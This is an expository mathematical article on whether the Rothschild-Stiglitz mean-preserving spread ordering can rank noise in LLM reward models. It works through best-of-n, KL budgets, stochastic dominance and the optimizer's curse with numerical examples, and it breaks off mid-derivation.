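# Can mean-preserving spreads rank the noise in reward models?

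## True rewards, proxy rewards and the principal's utility

Companies improve large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly by scoring their outputs. Each output receives a number, the reward, and an optimisation procedure favours outputs with high rewards. This number is rarely the quantity the company cares about. The company may want correct or helpful answers but have only another model's prediction of which answer people would prefer, or the results of a few tests. The true reward is the quantity the company cares about, and the proxy reward is the score the optimiser uses in its place. The difference between them is the error, which is called noise where it varies at random.

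The economics paper *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) defines when one random quantity is more variable than another. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the centre of a distribution to its tails without changing the mean, and it makes every risk-averse person who receives the quantity worse off. Nobody receives a proxy reward, however; an optimiser uses it to pick among outputs. The theorem therefore does not by itself show that a risk-averse developer should prefer one reward model to another whose errors are a mean-preserving spread of the first model's errors.

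### Where the scores come from

A reward model is usually a language model with its last step replaced so that it outputs one number for a whole response instead of predicting the next word. In a typical example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training general-purpose reasoning models, takes the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, puts a linear predictor on top of its last hidden layer, and trains it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people had preferred. A single pass through the data worked best. Reward models are usually trained on comparisons because people choose between two answers more easily and reliably than they grade one answer on a scale.

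To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives the preferred response the score $r^+$ and the other the score $r^-$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P = \frac{e^{r^+}}{e^{r^+}+e^{r^-}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log P$ over the dataset. A pair adds 0.31 to this loss if the preferred response leads by one point, and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Only the difference between the scores matters (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and the data do not determine the scale's zero point. The textbook *From Approximation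 to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility, and treats the formula as a local approximation to a messier process of human judgement.

The fitted scores can be quite unstable. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer to the question of who created Superman. The paper attributes such variation to the randomness of the training procedure and to small datasets, which contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, far less data than a language model sees in its main training. Where people or AI systems give scores directly, differences of opinion add to the variation.

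A programmed verifier, by contrast, is an ordinary program that checks an output, such as by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution or by running unit tests, which feed code set inputs and compare its outputs with the expected results. The true reward is then 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and the proxy is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A correct program must pass the public tests, but a wrong one can pass them too, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses. If a language model is the judge, it can also reject valid solutions. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a checker by its true-positive rate, the share of correct solutions that pass, and its false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that pass. If the two rates are equal, a pass gives no information about correctness.

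### How an optimiser uses the scores

The simplest optimiser picks the highest-scoring output from a fixed set. Best-of-n draws $n$ new outputs from a model for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. A softened version, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses, picks one of the $n$ at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. It approaches plain best-of-n as the multiplier on the score in the exponent increases, and reduces to an ordinary draw from the model when the multiplier is zero.

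Reinforcement learning changes the model. Over many rounds it raises the probability of outputs that scored well and lowers the probability of the rest, and so turns the starting model $\pi_0$, seen as a probability distribution over outputs, into a new distribution $\pi$, the policy. Developers usually limit how far the policy may move, and they measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

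$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

If a starting model gives each of two answers with probability one half, a policy that always gives the same answer has a divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69. A policy that gives one answer three times in four has a divergence of 0.13.

A KL budget is a cap on this quantity. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, state the developer's problem in this form: maximise the expected proxy reward subject to $D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le K$. In practice many developers subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times the divergence, from the reward and set no hard cap. As Lambert shows, the best policy under the penalty has a simple shape,

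$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{S(y)/\beta},$$

where $S(y)$ is the proxy reward of output $y$. Each extra $\beta$ points of score multiply an output's relative probability by about 2.7, whether the extra points come from true reward or from error.

Best-of-$n$ can be measured on the same scale. Its divergence from the starting model is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, a bound that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses to connect the two methods. In the two-answer example, best-of-2 with a fixed favourite returns the favourite three times in four, which gives a divergence of 0.13, below the bound of 0.19. The bound is 0.64 for $n=4$ and 3.6 for $n=100$, so the divergence grows slowly while the compute needed for sampling grows in proportion to $n$. Both $n$ and $K$ measure how strongly the optimiser optimises the proxy.

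### The principal and the gamble

Write $R_1,\dots,R_n$ for the true rewards of the candidate outputs and $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ for the errors. The optimiser sees only the proxy rewards

$$S_i=R_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

and on their basis it chooses one candidate, number $J$. The principal, the person or organisation for whom the optimiser works, then receives $R_J$, the true reward of the chosen output.

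Suppose three candidates have true rewards of 2, 5 and 6, and their scores have errors of +5, 0 and −2. The scores are then 7, 5 and 4. An optimiser that takes the highest score picks the first candidate, so the principal gets 2 when the third candidate would have given 6. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a similar three-option case, in which the worst option also had the most uncertain score. They drew the scores 1,000 times, and a policy fitted to the scores alone had a 39% chance of doing worse than an even split among the three options.

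Their model makes each error an independent normal draw with mean zero and a variance that can differ between outputs. Aouad and colleagues also treat the true rewards as independent normal draws. These assumptions simplify the mathematics, but the errors on two similar answers are probably similar, since the same network scores both. No one can observe the true reward directly, so in their experiments both groups use a separate reward model in its place (for Aouad and colleagues, one with 70 billion parameters). They therefore measure the distance between one proxy and another that they take to be better.

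The principal has a utility function $u$ and compares policies by the expected value of $u(R_J)$. Utility is increasing, because true reward is by definition what the principal wants. It is also concave, which means that a sure amount is at least as good as any gamble with the same mean. If $u(x)=\sqrt{x}$, a coin toss that gives a true reward of 100 or 0 has expected utility $\tfrac12\cdot 10+\tfrac12\cdot 0=5$, while a sure 50, the mean of the toss, has utility 7.07. A sure 25 also has utility 5, so this principal would give up to half of the mean to avoid the risk. Linear functions are concave too, so the definition includes a risk-neutral principal with $u(x)=x$, who compares policies only by their mean true reward.

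Rothschild and Stiglitz define a risk averter as someone with concave utility, which need not be increasing. In a footnote they explain that requiring it to increase would gain them nothing. Since $u(x)=x$ and $u(x)=-x$ are both concave, two gambles must have the same mean if one has no higher expected utility than the other for every concave $u$. For a principal who wants more true reward, the requirement matters when means differ, because it excludes $-x$. A gamble can then be worse because it has a lower mean, is riskier, or both.

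Some comparisons do not depend on risk aversion. One distribution of outcomes first-order dominates another if, for every level $x$, its probability of ending at or below $x$ is no higher. Suppose one policy yields true rewards of 0, 50 and 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and another yields them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first policy dominates because its chance of yielding 0 is 20% against 30%, and its chance of yielding 50 or less is 50% against 60%. The MIT lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* prove that this condition holds exactly when everyone who likes more to less weakly prefers the dominant distribution, whatever their attitude to risk. If the condition holds, the dominant distribution's reward is at least as high at every percentile, so everyone who likes more to less weakly prefers it. If the condition fails at some level $x^*$, a person who cares only about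 getting more than $x^*$ prefers the other distribution.

Two distributions cannot be ranked by both first-order dominance and mean-preserving spreads unless they are identical. If one distribution is at least as high as the other at every percentile and higher at some, its mean is higher. So if noise in a reward model leaves the principal with a first-order dominated outcome, even a risk-neutral principal is worse off. Rothschild and Stiglitz's ordering does not describe this harm, because it only compares distributions with equal means.

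### Two questions and three distributions

A proof that noise lowers the principal's utility does not show that every increase in noise lowers it further. An optimiser given the true rewards can pick the best candidate available, so no error can improve its choice. Two noisy proxies have no such fixed ranking, because either may lead to a wrong choice. The principal's utility depends on which candidate is chosen, not on the size of the errors. In the example with rewards 2, 5 and 6, an error of +10 on the third candidate would have been the largest of all but would have done no harm, because that candidate was already the best.

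Developers cannot get an exact reward model, so they mostly choose between more noise and less, by deciding whether to pay for more comparisons or train a larger reward model. Aouad and colleagues varied both, with up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They also varied the noise in the preference labels by dividing the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a scale factor. A larger factor brings each label closer to a coin toss. The error $\varepsilon$ is what remains in the fitted scores after training on many such labels, so it is distinct from the label noise.

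The word "spread" needs the same care, since noise can act on at least three distributions: the proxy scores, the true reward that the principal ends up with, and the optimiser's estimates of true reward. These estimates can differ from the scores because an optimiser with information about how the errors are distributed can work out the average true reward of outputs with a given score. Whether a noisier proxy is riskier depends on which of these distributions is meant.

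A small example shows how they differ. Each candidate has a true reward of 40 or 60 with equal probability, and the noise adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. A score of 30 therefore means the true reward is 40, and a score of 70 means it is 60. A score of 50 is equally likely to come from either, so the estimate is 50. The optimiser draws two candidates and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties with a coin toss.

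| Distribution | Exact scores | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score of one candidate | 40 (1/2), 60 (1/2) | 30 (1/4), 50 (1/2), 70 (1/4) |
| Estimated true reward of one candidate | 40 (1/2), 60 (1/2) | 40 (1/4), 50 (1/2), 60 (1/4) |
| True reward the principal receives | 40 (1/4), 60 (3/4) | 40 (5/16), 60 (11/16) |

The noise spreads the proxy scores around an unchanged mean of 50 and doubles their variance from 100 to 200. It also pulls the estimates closer to that same mean, halving their variance to 50. The mean of the true reward that the principal receives drops from 55 to 53.75, so this change is neither a mean-preserving spread nor a mean-preserving contraction. The outcome under exact scores first-order dominates the outcome under noisy scores. This is a single example with two candidates, and it compares noisy scores only with exact ones.

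## The Rothschild-Stiglitz theorem and what it ranks

Rothschild and Stiglitz begin with four ways in which a random quantity $Y$ might be more variable than another quantity $X$: $Y$ might equal $X$ plus noise, be worse than $X$ for everyone with concave utility, have more probability in its tails, or have a higher variance. Their main theorem is that the first three give the same ordering, which differs from the ordering by variance.

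### Noise, tails and shortfalls

The noise definition requires

$$Y \overset{d}{=} X+Z,\qquad E[Z\mid X]=0,$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. The noise $Z$ must average zero at every value of $X$, in other words be conditionally mean-zero. If $X$ is a lottery ticket, $Y$ is a ticket that sometimes replaces a prize with a further ticket whose expected value equals that prize.

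It is not enough for the noise to be uncorrelated with $X$, a point on which Rothschild and Stiglitz corrected earlier versions of their paper. Suppose answers worth 30, 60 and 90 are equally common, and a judge overrates the worst and best answers by 10 and underrates the middle ones by 20. The errors average zero overall and are uncorrelated with the true values. The scores are 40, 40 and 100, with a variance of 800, compared with 600 for the true values. But the lowest score is 40 and the lowest true value is 30, so someone who mainly fears very low values would prefer the scores to the true values.

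For the tails definition, a single mean-preserving spread changes the probabilities of four points $a_1<a_2<a_3<a_4$. Some probability moves from $a_2$ down to $a_1$ and some from $a_3$ up to $a_4$, in amounts that keep the mean. One such step cannot be the whole definition, because "riskier" should be transitive: if a second spread follows the first, the end result should count as riskier than the start. After one spread the two cumulative distribution functions cross once, but after several they can cross many times. The paper therefore uses areas. Let $F$ and $G$ be the cumulative distribution functions of $X$ and $Y$, both on the interval from 0 to 1 (rescaling takes care of any other bounded range), and let

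$$T(y)=\int_0^y \big[G(x)-F(x)\big]\,dx .$$

$Y$ is riskier than $X$ if $T(1)=0$ and $T(y)\ge 0$ for every $y$ in between. These are the integral conditions.

A draw of $X$ falls short of a target $y$ by $\max(y-X,0)$, and the average shortfall equals the area under $F$ up to $y$. So $T(y)$ is the average shortfall of $Y$ below $y$ minus that of $X$. The integral conditions hold when the means are equal and $Y$'s average shortfall is at least as large as $X$'s at every target.

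Suppose $X$ pays 4 or 6 with equal probability. When $X$ pays 4, $Y$ also pays 4. When $X$ pays 6, $Y$ pays 2 with probability 1/3 and 8 with probability 2/3, which averages to 6, so $X$ and $Y$ both have a mean of 5. Overall, $Y$ pays 2 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 1/2 and 8 with probability 1/3.

| Target $y$ | Average shortfall of $X$ | Average shortfall of $Y$ | $T(y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
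| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 5/3 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

$T$ is linear between these targets, so it is never negative, and $Y$ is riskier than $X$. With $u(x)=\sqrt{x}$, expected utility is 2.22 for $X$ and 2.18 for $Y$.

### Why the definitions coincide

The proof goes round in a circle, from noise to concave utility, from there to the integral conditions, and from those back to noise.

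By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. For any fixed value $x$ of $X$, the noise averages zero, so $E[u(x+Z)\mid X=x]\le u(x)$. Averaging over all values of $x$ gives $E[u(Y)]\le E[u(X)]$. In the example, the lottery that replaces the 6 has an expected utility of 2.36, compared with 2.45 for a sure 6.

For the next step, suppose that everyone with concave utility weakly prefers $X$. Pick any target $y$ and consider a person whose utility is $-\max(y-x,0)$, who cares only about shortfalls below $y$. This function is concave, so this person also weakly prefers $X$, which means exactly that $T(y)\ge 0$. The utilities $x$ and $-x$ force the means to be equal, and hence $T(1)=0$. For smooth utilities one can also go directly the other way. Integrating by parts twice gives

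$$E[u(X)]-E[u(Y)]=-\int_0^1 u''(y)\,T(y)\,dy ,$$

which cannot be negative, because $u''\le 0$ for a concave function and $T\ge 0$. The formula also gives the size of the loss, which is large if the utility function bends sharply at levels where $T$ is large.

The hardest step is getting from the integral conditions back to noise. Rothschild and Stiglitz break the difference between two discrete distributions into a finite chain of single spreads. Each spread is equivalent to replacing some values with lotteries of the same mean. Successive replacements still preserve the mean at every starting value, so the whole chain is equivalent to adding conditionally mean-zero noise once. A limiting argument extends the result to all distributions on a bounded interval.

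Lemma 1, which builds the chain, contains a mistake. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) reported an error in the construction of the spread in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, a comment in the same journal. They modified the construction and found that all the original paper's conclusions stood. Eric Rasmusen and Emmanuel Petrakis had published a fix in 1992 for what Rasmusen regards as a different flaw, taking the probability from one central point instead of two. Rasmusen (2019) recounts in *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"* that Rothschild agreed by letter that the proof had a glitch, and that Stiglitz never replied.

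Whether a chain of spreads always exists depends on how a spread is defined. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, explains that Rajat Deb and Tae Kun Seo showed in 2011 that a chain of the original four-point spreads does not always exist. A chain of three-point spreads, such as the one in the example that moves probability from 6 to 2 and 8, always does. At each step, Abe finds the lowest three values at which the probability still has to rise, fall and rise, and shifts as much as possible from the middle value to the outer two. The failure of four-point chains never cast doubt on the equivalence of noise, concave utility and the integral conditions. Mathematicians had proved much of that equivalence earlier, as Rothschild and Stiglitz acknowledged in 1972.

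### Pairs that the order leaves unranked

Many pairs of distributions with equal means can't be ranked. Suppose policy A gives a true reward of 0 with probability 10% and 10 with probability 90%, while policy B gives 7 with probability 80% and 17 with probability 20%. Both have a mean of 9. At a target of 7, A has an average shortfall of 0.7 and B has none. At a target of 10, A's average shortfall is 1 and B's is 2.4. $T$ therefore changes sign, and risk-averse principals disagree about which policy is better. A principal with $u(x)=\sqrt{x}$ prefers B, with an expected utility of 2.94 against 2.85 for A. A principal with $u(x)=\min(x,10)$, who gains nothing from reward above 10, prefers A, by 9 to 7.6.

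Variance ranks A as less risky than B, since their variances are 9 and 16, but this ranking is wrong for the principal with the square-root utility. Putting $u(x)=-x^2$ into the formula for the loss shows why the two orderings differ. For equal means, the difference in variance is twice the total signed area under $T$. A riskier distribution always has a variance at least as high, but a higher variance shows only that the positive parts of $T$ outweigh the negative ones. Rothschild and Stiglitz state that variance correctly ranks equal-mean distributions for a given person only if that person's utility is quadratic.

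The two orderings agree within some families of distributions, including normal distributions with a common mean, where raising the variance is equivalent to adding independent normal noise. The 1970 theorem covered only bounded quantities, but *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk* (Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson, 2004) defines the order for any two distributions with equal finite means. So for the normal errors in the model of Banerjee and colleagues, a larger variance means a riskier error, but this doesn't establish that the reward model is worse.

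### Applying the order to scores

Suppose the principal were paid the proxy score of an output drawn at random from the model. If the errors are conditionally mean-zero, $S=R+\varepsilon$ fits the noise definition, so by the theorem every risk-averse principal would prefer to be paid the true reward. Adding more conditionally mean-zero noise to the scores would make the payment even worse for them.

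The principal receives the true reward of the chosen output, and one can learn little from the distribution of the scores about how good the choice will be. Rothschild and Stiglitz warn that their noise condition "does not mean that Y = X + Z". It means only that Y and X + Z have the same distribution, and two quantities with the same distribution can be otherwise unrelated.

In the example where outputs are worth 40 or 60 and the optimiser keeps the higher-scoring of two, suppose each output's score is a fresh coin toss between 40 and 60, independent of its true reward. An optimiser that follows these scores picks at random. But the scores have the same distribution as the true reward, so the order ranks them level with exact scores and above the scores with noise of plus or minus 10.

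| Score | Variance of the score | Mean true reward received |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Independent copy | 100 | 50 |
| Exact | 100 | 55 |
| True reward plus or minus 10 | 200 | 53.75 |

The constant score is the least risky distribution with a mean of 50, so everyone with concave utility would prefer it to any of the others, even though it is useless for guiding the choice.

Requiring the error to average zero at every level of the true reward does not repair the ranking, although it excludes the copy and the constant, which are both 10 too low on average when an output is worth 60. Suppose one reward model adds or subtracts 20 with equal probability, so that an output worth 40 scores 20 or 60 and an output worth 60 scores 40 or 80. A second model gives an output worth 60 a score of 80 or 60 with probability 3/8 each, and of 40 or 20 with probability 1/8 each. For an output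 worth 40, it gives 80 or 60 with probability 1/8 each, and 40 or 20 with probability 3/8 each. Both models' errors average zero at each true reward, and both models produce the scores 20, 40, 60 and 80 equally often.

These two distributions of scores are identical, so the order ranks them as equal. But the plus-or-minus-20 error never gives outputs of different worth the same score, so an optimiser that knows about the error can work out every true reward and obtain 55 on average from two candidates. With the other reward model, a score of 60 or 80 means only that the output is worth 60 with probability 3/4, and an optimiser can obtain at most 52.5 on average.

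### Spread that the optimiser can see

Spread can even help the principal. If the optimiser selects by true reward, the principal receives $\max(R_1,\dots,R_n)$. The maximum is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality works in the opposite direction, and spreading one candidate's true reward, independently of the others, raises the expected maximum or leaves it unchanged. If two candidates are each worth exactly 50, the better one is worth 50. If each is independently worth 40 or 60 with equal probability, the better one is worth 55 on average, and if each is worth 20 or 80, it is worth 65. The average rises because the principal receives the low reward only when both candidates have it.

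This is a gain in the mean, and a very risk-averse principal might not want it, because the 20-or-80 candidates are both worth only 20 a quarter of the time. If one candidate is a sure 50 and only the other varies, the principal never ends up below 50, so even the most cautious principal can only gain from having the second candidate.

The choice between a sure amount and a risky one has the structure of a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price. Rasmusen (2004) gives the conventional theorem that an option's value does not fall when its underlying asset undergoes a mean-preserving spread. This result follows from the integral conditions. An option to buy at price $k$ pays $\max(X-k,0)$, which equals the shortfall $\max(k-X,0)$ plus $X-k$. When the means are equal, switching to the riskier asset therefore raises the option's expected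 payoff by $T(k)$. In the example with payments of 4 or 6, an option to buy at 6 is worthless before the spread and has an expected payoff of 2/3 after it. So $T$ measures both the harm to someone who must accept the draw and the gain to someone who can refuse it. Mandler (2017) argues that risk has a similar advantage in new technologies, where it raises expected output but also makes consumption more variable.

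An optimiser usually has only a signal of the true reward $R$, such as a noisy score. Its estimate $M$ is the posterior mean, the average true reward given the signal. At each value of $M$ the true reward averages $M$, so $R$ equals $M$ plus noise with mean zero given $M$. The true rewards are therefore riskier than the estimates. When the optimiser gets more information, its old estimate is the average of the possible new ones, so by the same argument the new estimates are a mean-preserving spread of the old. With no information every estimate equals the overall mean, and with full information the estimates are as spread out as the true rewards.

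Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, use this connection to determine which distributions of posterior means a signal can produce. They represent each distribution by the integral of its cumulative distribution function, as in the 1970 paper, and combine this representation with Blackwell's theorem, which links how informative signals are to how valuable they are for decisions.

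In the 40-or-60 example, the noise narrows the distribution of estimates, so the higher of two estimates averages 53.75 instead of 55. A developer who treated a wider distribution of estimates as a sign of danger would therefore prefer the less informative reward model.

### Risk that remains after the choice

A person who has to choose before the outcome is known cannot discard the bad draws. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1971) applied their definition to such choices in *Increasing risk II*, and Kimball (1989) restates their general result in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*. Suppose someone chooses $\delta$ to maximise $E[V(\theta,\delta)]$, where $\theta$ is random. More risk in $\theta$ raises the best $\delta$ if the marginal value $\partial V/\partial\delta$ is a convex function of $\theta$, and lowers it if the marginal value is concave.

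Which case applies depends on the curvature of marginal value, so risk aversion, which concerns the curvature of utility, does not determine it alone. In Kimball's main example, people whose future income becomes riskier save more if their marginal utility is convex, which is true of some concave utility functions but not all.

According to Chateauneuf and colleagues, the sequel considers an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. It shows that a spread of the risky asset's return lowers the expected utility of the best portfolio but does not necessarily lower the share in the risky asset. For example, suppose each unit invested in the risky asset loses 1 or gains 3 with equal probability, and the investor's utility equals the total gain or loss, except that gains above 6 add nothing. The best investment is 2 units, which lose 2 or gain 6, for an expected utility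 of 2. Now suppose the gain of 3 becomes a gain of 2 with probability 0.9 or 12 with probability 0.1, which has the same mean. The best investment rises to 3 units, because the investor now needs 3 units to reach 6 when the gain is 2 per unit. Expected utility falls to 1.5.

The same ambiguity applies to prices. *Changes in Risk and Asset Prices* (Gollier and Schlesinger, 2001) shows that the market price of a risky asset does not necessarily fall when its payoff becomes riskier, even if everyone is risk-averse.

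A developer who sets a KL budget also chooses before knowing how the outputs will turn out. Suppose a noisier reward model made the true reward riskier at every budget without changing its mean. Every risk-averse developer would be worse off, but their best budget would not necessarily be smaller.

### Ranking the outcomes

The order does answer the principal's question if one applies it to the true reward of the chosen output, $R_J$. Since noise often lowers the mean of $R_J$, the comparison needs second-order dominance, which extends the order to unequal means. One distribution second-order dominates another if everyone with increasing concave utility weakly prefers it. A standard theorem splits the dominated outcome into parts,

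$$R_{\text{worse}} \overset{d}{=} R_{\text{better}}-\eta+\epsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is never negative and $\epsilon$ averages zero at every value of $R_{\text{better}}-\eta$. The term $\eta$ is a loss that anyone would dislike, and $\epsilon$ is a mean-preserving spread that only the risk-averse dislike.

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) uses second-order dominance in this way to compare optimisation procedures. Each procedure uses $n$ data points from an unknown probability distribution to try to minimise an objective that depends on that distribution. Empirical optimisation treats the data as if they were the whole distribution. Other procedures add a penalty to the objective, or guard against the worst case among distributions close to the data. Lam measures each procedure by its optimality gap, which is the true objective value of its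 solution minus the lowest possible value. The gap is random because it depends on the sampled data.

Lam proves that, in large samples, the gap of empirical optimisation is at least as good by second-order dominance as the gap of any modified version whose adjustment shrinks to zero as the data grow. In the proof, Lam writes the modified procedure's gap as the gap of empirical optimisation plus a positive term and conditionally mean-zero noise. The modification therefore adds both bias and variability, so everyone who dislikes both large gaps and risk ranks empirical optimisation at least as high.

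The result does not show that developers should drop their KL penalties. It requires a smooth problem and far more data than there are quantities to choose, and Lam notes that the alternatives have good uses elsewhere. Best-of-$n$ is not smooth, because a tiny change in one score can switch the choice to a different output, and language models have billions of parameters. Lam's choice to rank the losses that the decision-maker incurs, rather than the errors in the data that led to them, does carry over.

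In the 40-or-60 example, noise of plus or minus 10 gives the principal a 40 instead of a 60 in one case out of sixteen. All of this harm is in $\eta$, and $\epsilon$ is zero, even though the change to the scores was a pure mean-preserving spread.

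## An optimiser that takes scores at face value

A face-value optimiser picks the candidate with the highest proxy reward, without correcting for error. The optimiser in the 40-or-60 example worked this way, and so does best-of-$n$. With exact scores, it always picks the best available candidate, so noise can never raise the principal's true reward. The outcome under exact scores therefore first-order dominates the outcome under noise, whether or not utility is concave. The errors need not be unbiased or independent, but each candidate's true reward must already be fixed when the optimiser chooses.

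The guarantee is weaker for an optimiser that chooses a whole policy within a KL budget. With exact scores, this optimiser achieves the highest mean true reward the budget allows, so a risk-neutral principal can't gain from noise. But the policy with the highest mean does not always have the highest expected utility, so a principal with curved utility might by luck do better with a noisy proxy.

### Best-of-n with normal errors

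How much harm noise does depends on the distributions. Suppose the true rewards are independent standard normal draws, and the errors are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Each proxy score is then normal with variance $1+s^2$. Let $m(n)$ be the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The highest of $n$ proxy scores averages $m(n)\sqrt{1+s^2}$.

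Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula that turns this score into a true reward. With both means at zero it is

$$E[R\mid S]=S\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}=\frac{S}{1+s^2}.$$

A point of proxy score is worth half a point of true reward at $s=1$ and a fifth of a point at $s=2$. Applying this to the winner gives a mean true reward of $m(n)/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. For best-of-100:

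| Noise spread $s$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy score of the winner | 2.51 | 3.55 | 5.61 |
| Mean true reward of the winner | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| Mean error of the winner | 0 | 1.77 | 4.49 |
| Standard deviation of the winner's true reward | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The proxy score rises with the noise while the true reward falls, so a developer who watched only the scores would think the noisiest reward model was the best. The noise also wastes most of the compute used for sampling. With $s=1$, best-of-100 does only as well as best-of-16 with exact scores, and with $s=2$ it does slightly worse than best-of-5. To make up for noise of $s=1$, the developer would need about 3,000 candidates instead of 100, because $m(n)$ grows very slowly. It never exceeds $\sqrt{2\log n}$, a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-$n$, uses to limit what any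 selection method can achieve.

There is some evidence that real reward models behave like this. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of training comparisons 500-fold and tracked the highest reward that best-of-$n$ reached, as measured by their stand-in for the true reward. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as a model of choosing among normal draws predicts. The fit was excellent for the smallest proxy ($R^2=0.992$), but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The data are therefore stronger evidence of slow growth than of normality.

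Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the formula on a different kind of selection. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the version that scored best on a small set of tasks. Accuracy on that set is the proxy, and accuracy on held-out tasks stands in for the true reward. With 16 tasks, the winner's real lead over its group's average was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The normal model predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. The error fell to 0.034 when they used the actual distribution of the rewrites' effects, which had heavier tails than the normal.

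The normal model also fails to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under strong optimisation, because it implies that true reward always rises with the proxy score. They concluded that the noise must have some other distribution, or that something besides noise was involved.

### The optimizer's curse

In the table, the errors average zero over all candidates but 1.77 or 4.49 among the winners. Selection causes this, because a high score is partly due to a high true reward and partly to a positive error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that someone who picks the highest of several unbiased estimates and takes it at face value should expect to be disappointed.

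The proof, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out, takes two steps. Let $B$ be the candidate that is truly best and $J$ the one with the highest score. Then $S_J\ge S_B$ and $R_J\le R_B$, so

$$S_J-R_J\;\ge\;S_B-R_B=\varepsilon_B .$$

The right-hand side is the error of one fixed candidate and averages zero, so the winner's error averages at least zero. If all candidates are equally good, their scores differ only in their errors, and the winner is the candidate with the largest error. Arbuzov (2026) makes the same point in *Decision System Engineering* about several evaluators who judge the same item.

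*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a paper on improving AI agents, uses a general bound. If $K$ candidates have errors with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the winner's mean error is at most $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$. The errors need not be normal or independent. The bound is loose for small groups: for four candidates it is $1.67s$, while independent normal errors on equally good candidates give $1.03s$.

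The size of the overestimate is a poor guide to how much the principal loses. Smith and Winkler considered three options with true values $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, and independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. A mistake in their simulation made their original figures for the overestimate too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them, raising the figure at $\Delta=1$ from 0.22 to 0.54. The table gives their corrected values, with a last column calculated from the same assumptions.

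| Gap $\Delta$ | Mean overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best | Mean true value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

When the options are equally good, the overestimate is largest, but the principal loses nothing by picking any of them. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says the curse is that the decision-maker overvalues the choice, not that the choice is bad. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on picking the best treatment in a randomised experiment, treats the overestimate and the lost value as separate objectives and finds that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about.

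In Hu and Tang's experiments, reducing noise by using more selection tasks also greatly reduced overestimation but did not always improve held-out accuracy. After many rounds of rewriting, the final instruction's score on the selection tasks exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256. Held-out accuracy improved with the larger set on TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, but not on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The experiments reused the same selection tasks in every round, which the simple theory does not cover.

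### Multiplying the errors by a constant

Two noisy proxies have no fixed ranking in general, but increasing the noise by multiplying all the errors by the same constant greater than one never helps.

Write the scores as $S_i=R_i+s\,\eta_i$, where $s>0$ is the noise scale. Dividing every score by $s$ does not change which is highest, so the optimiser picks the candidate with the largest value of

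$$L R_i+\eta_i,\qquad L=1/s .$$

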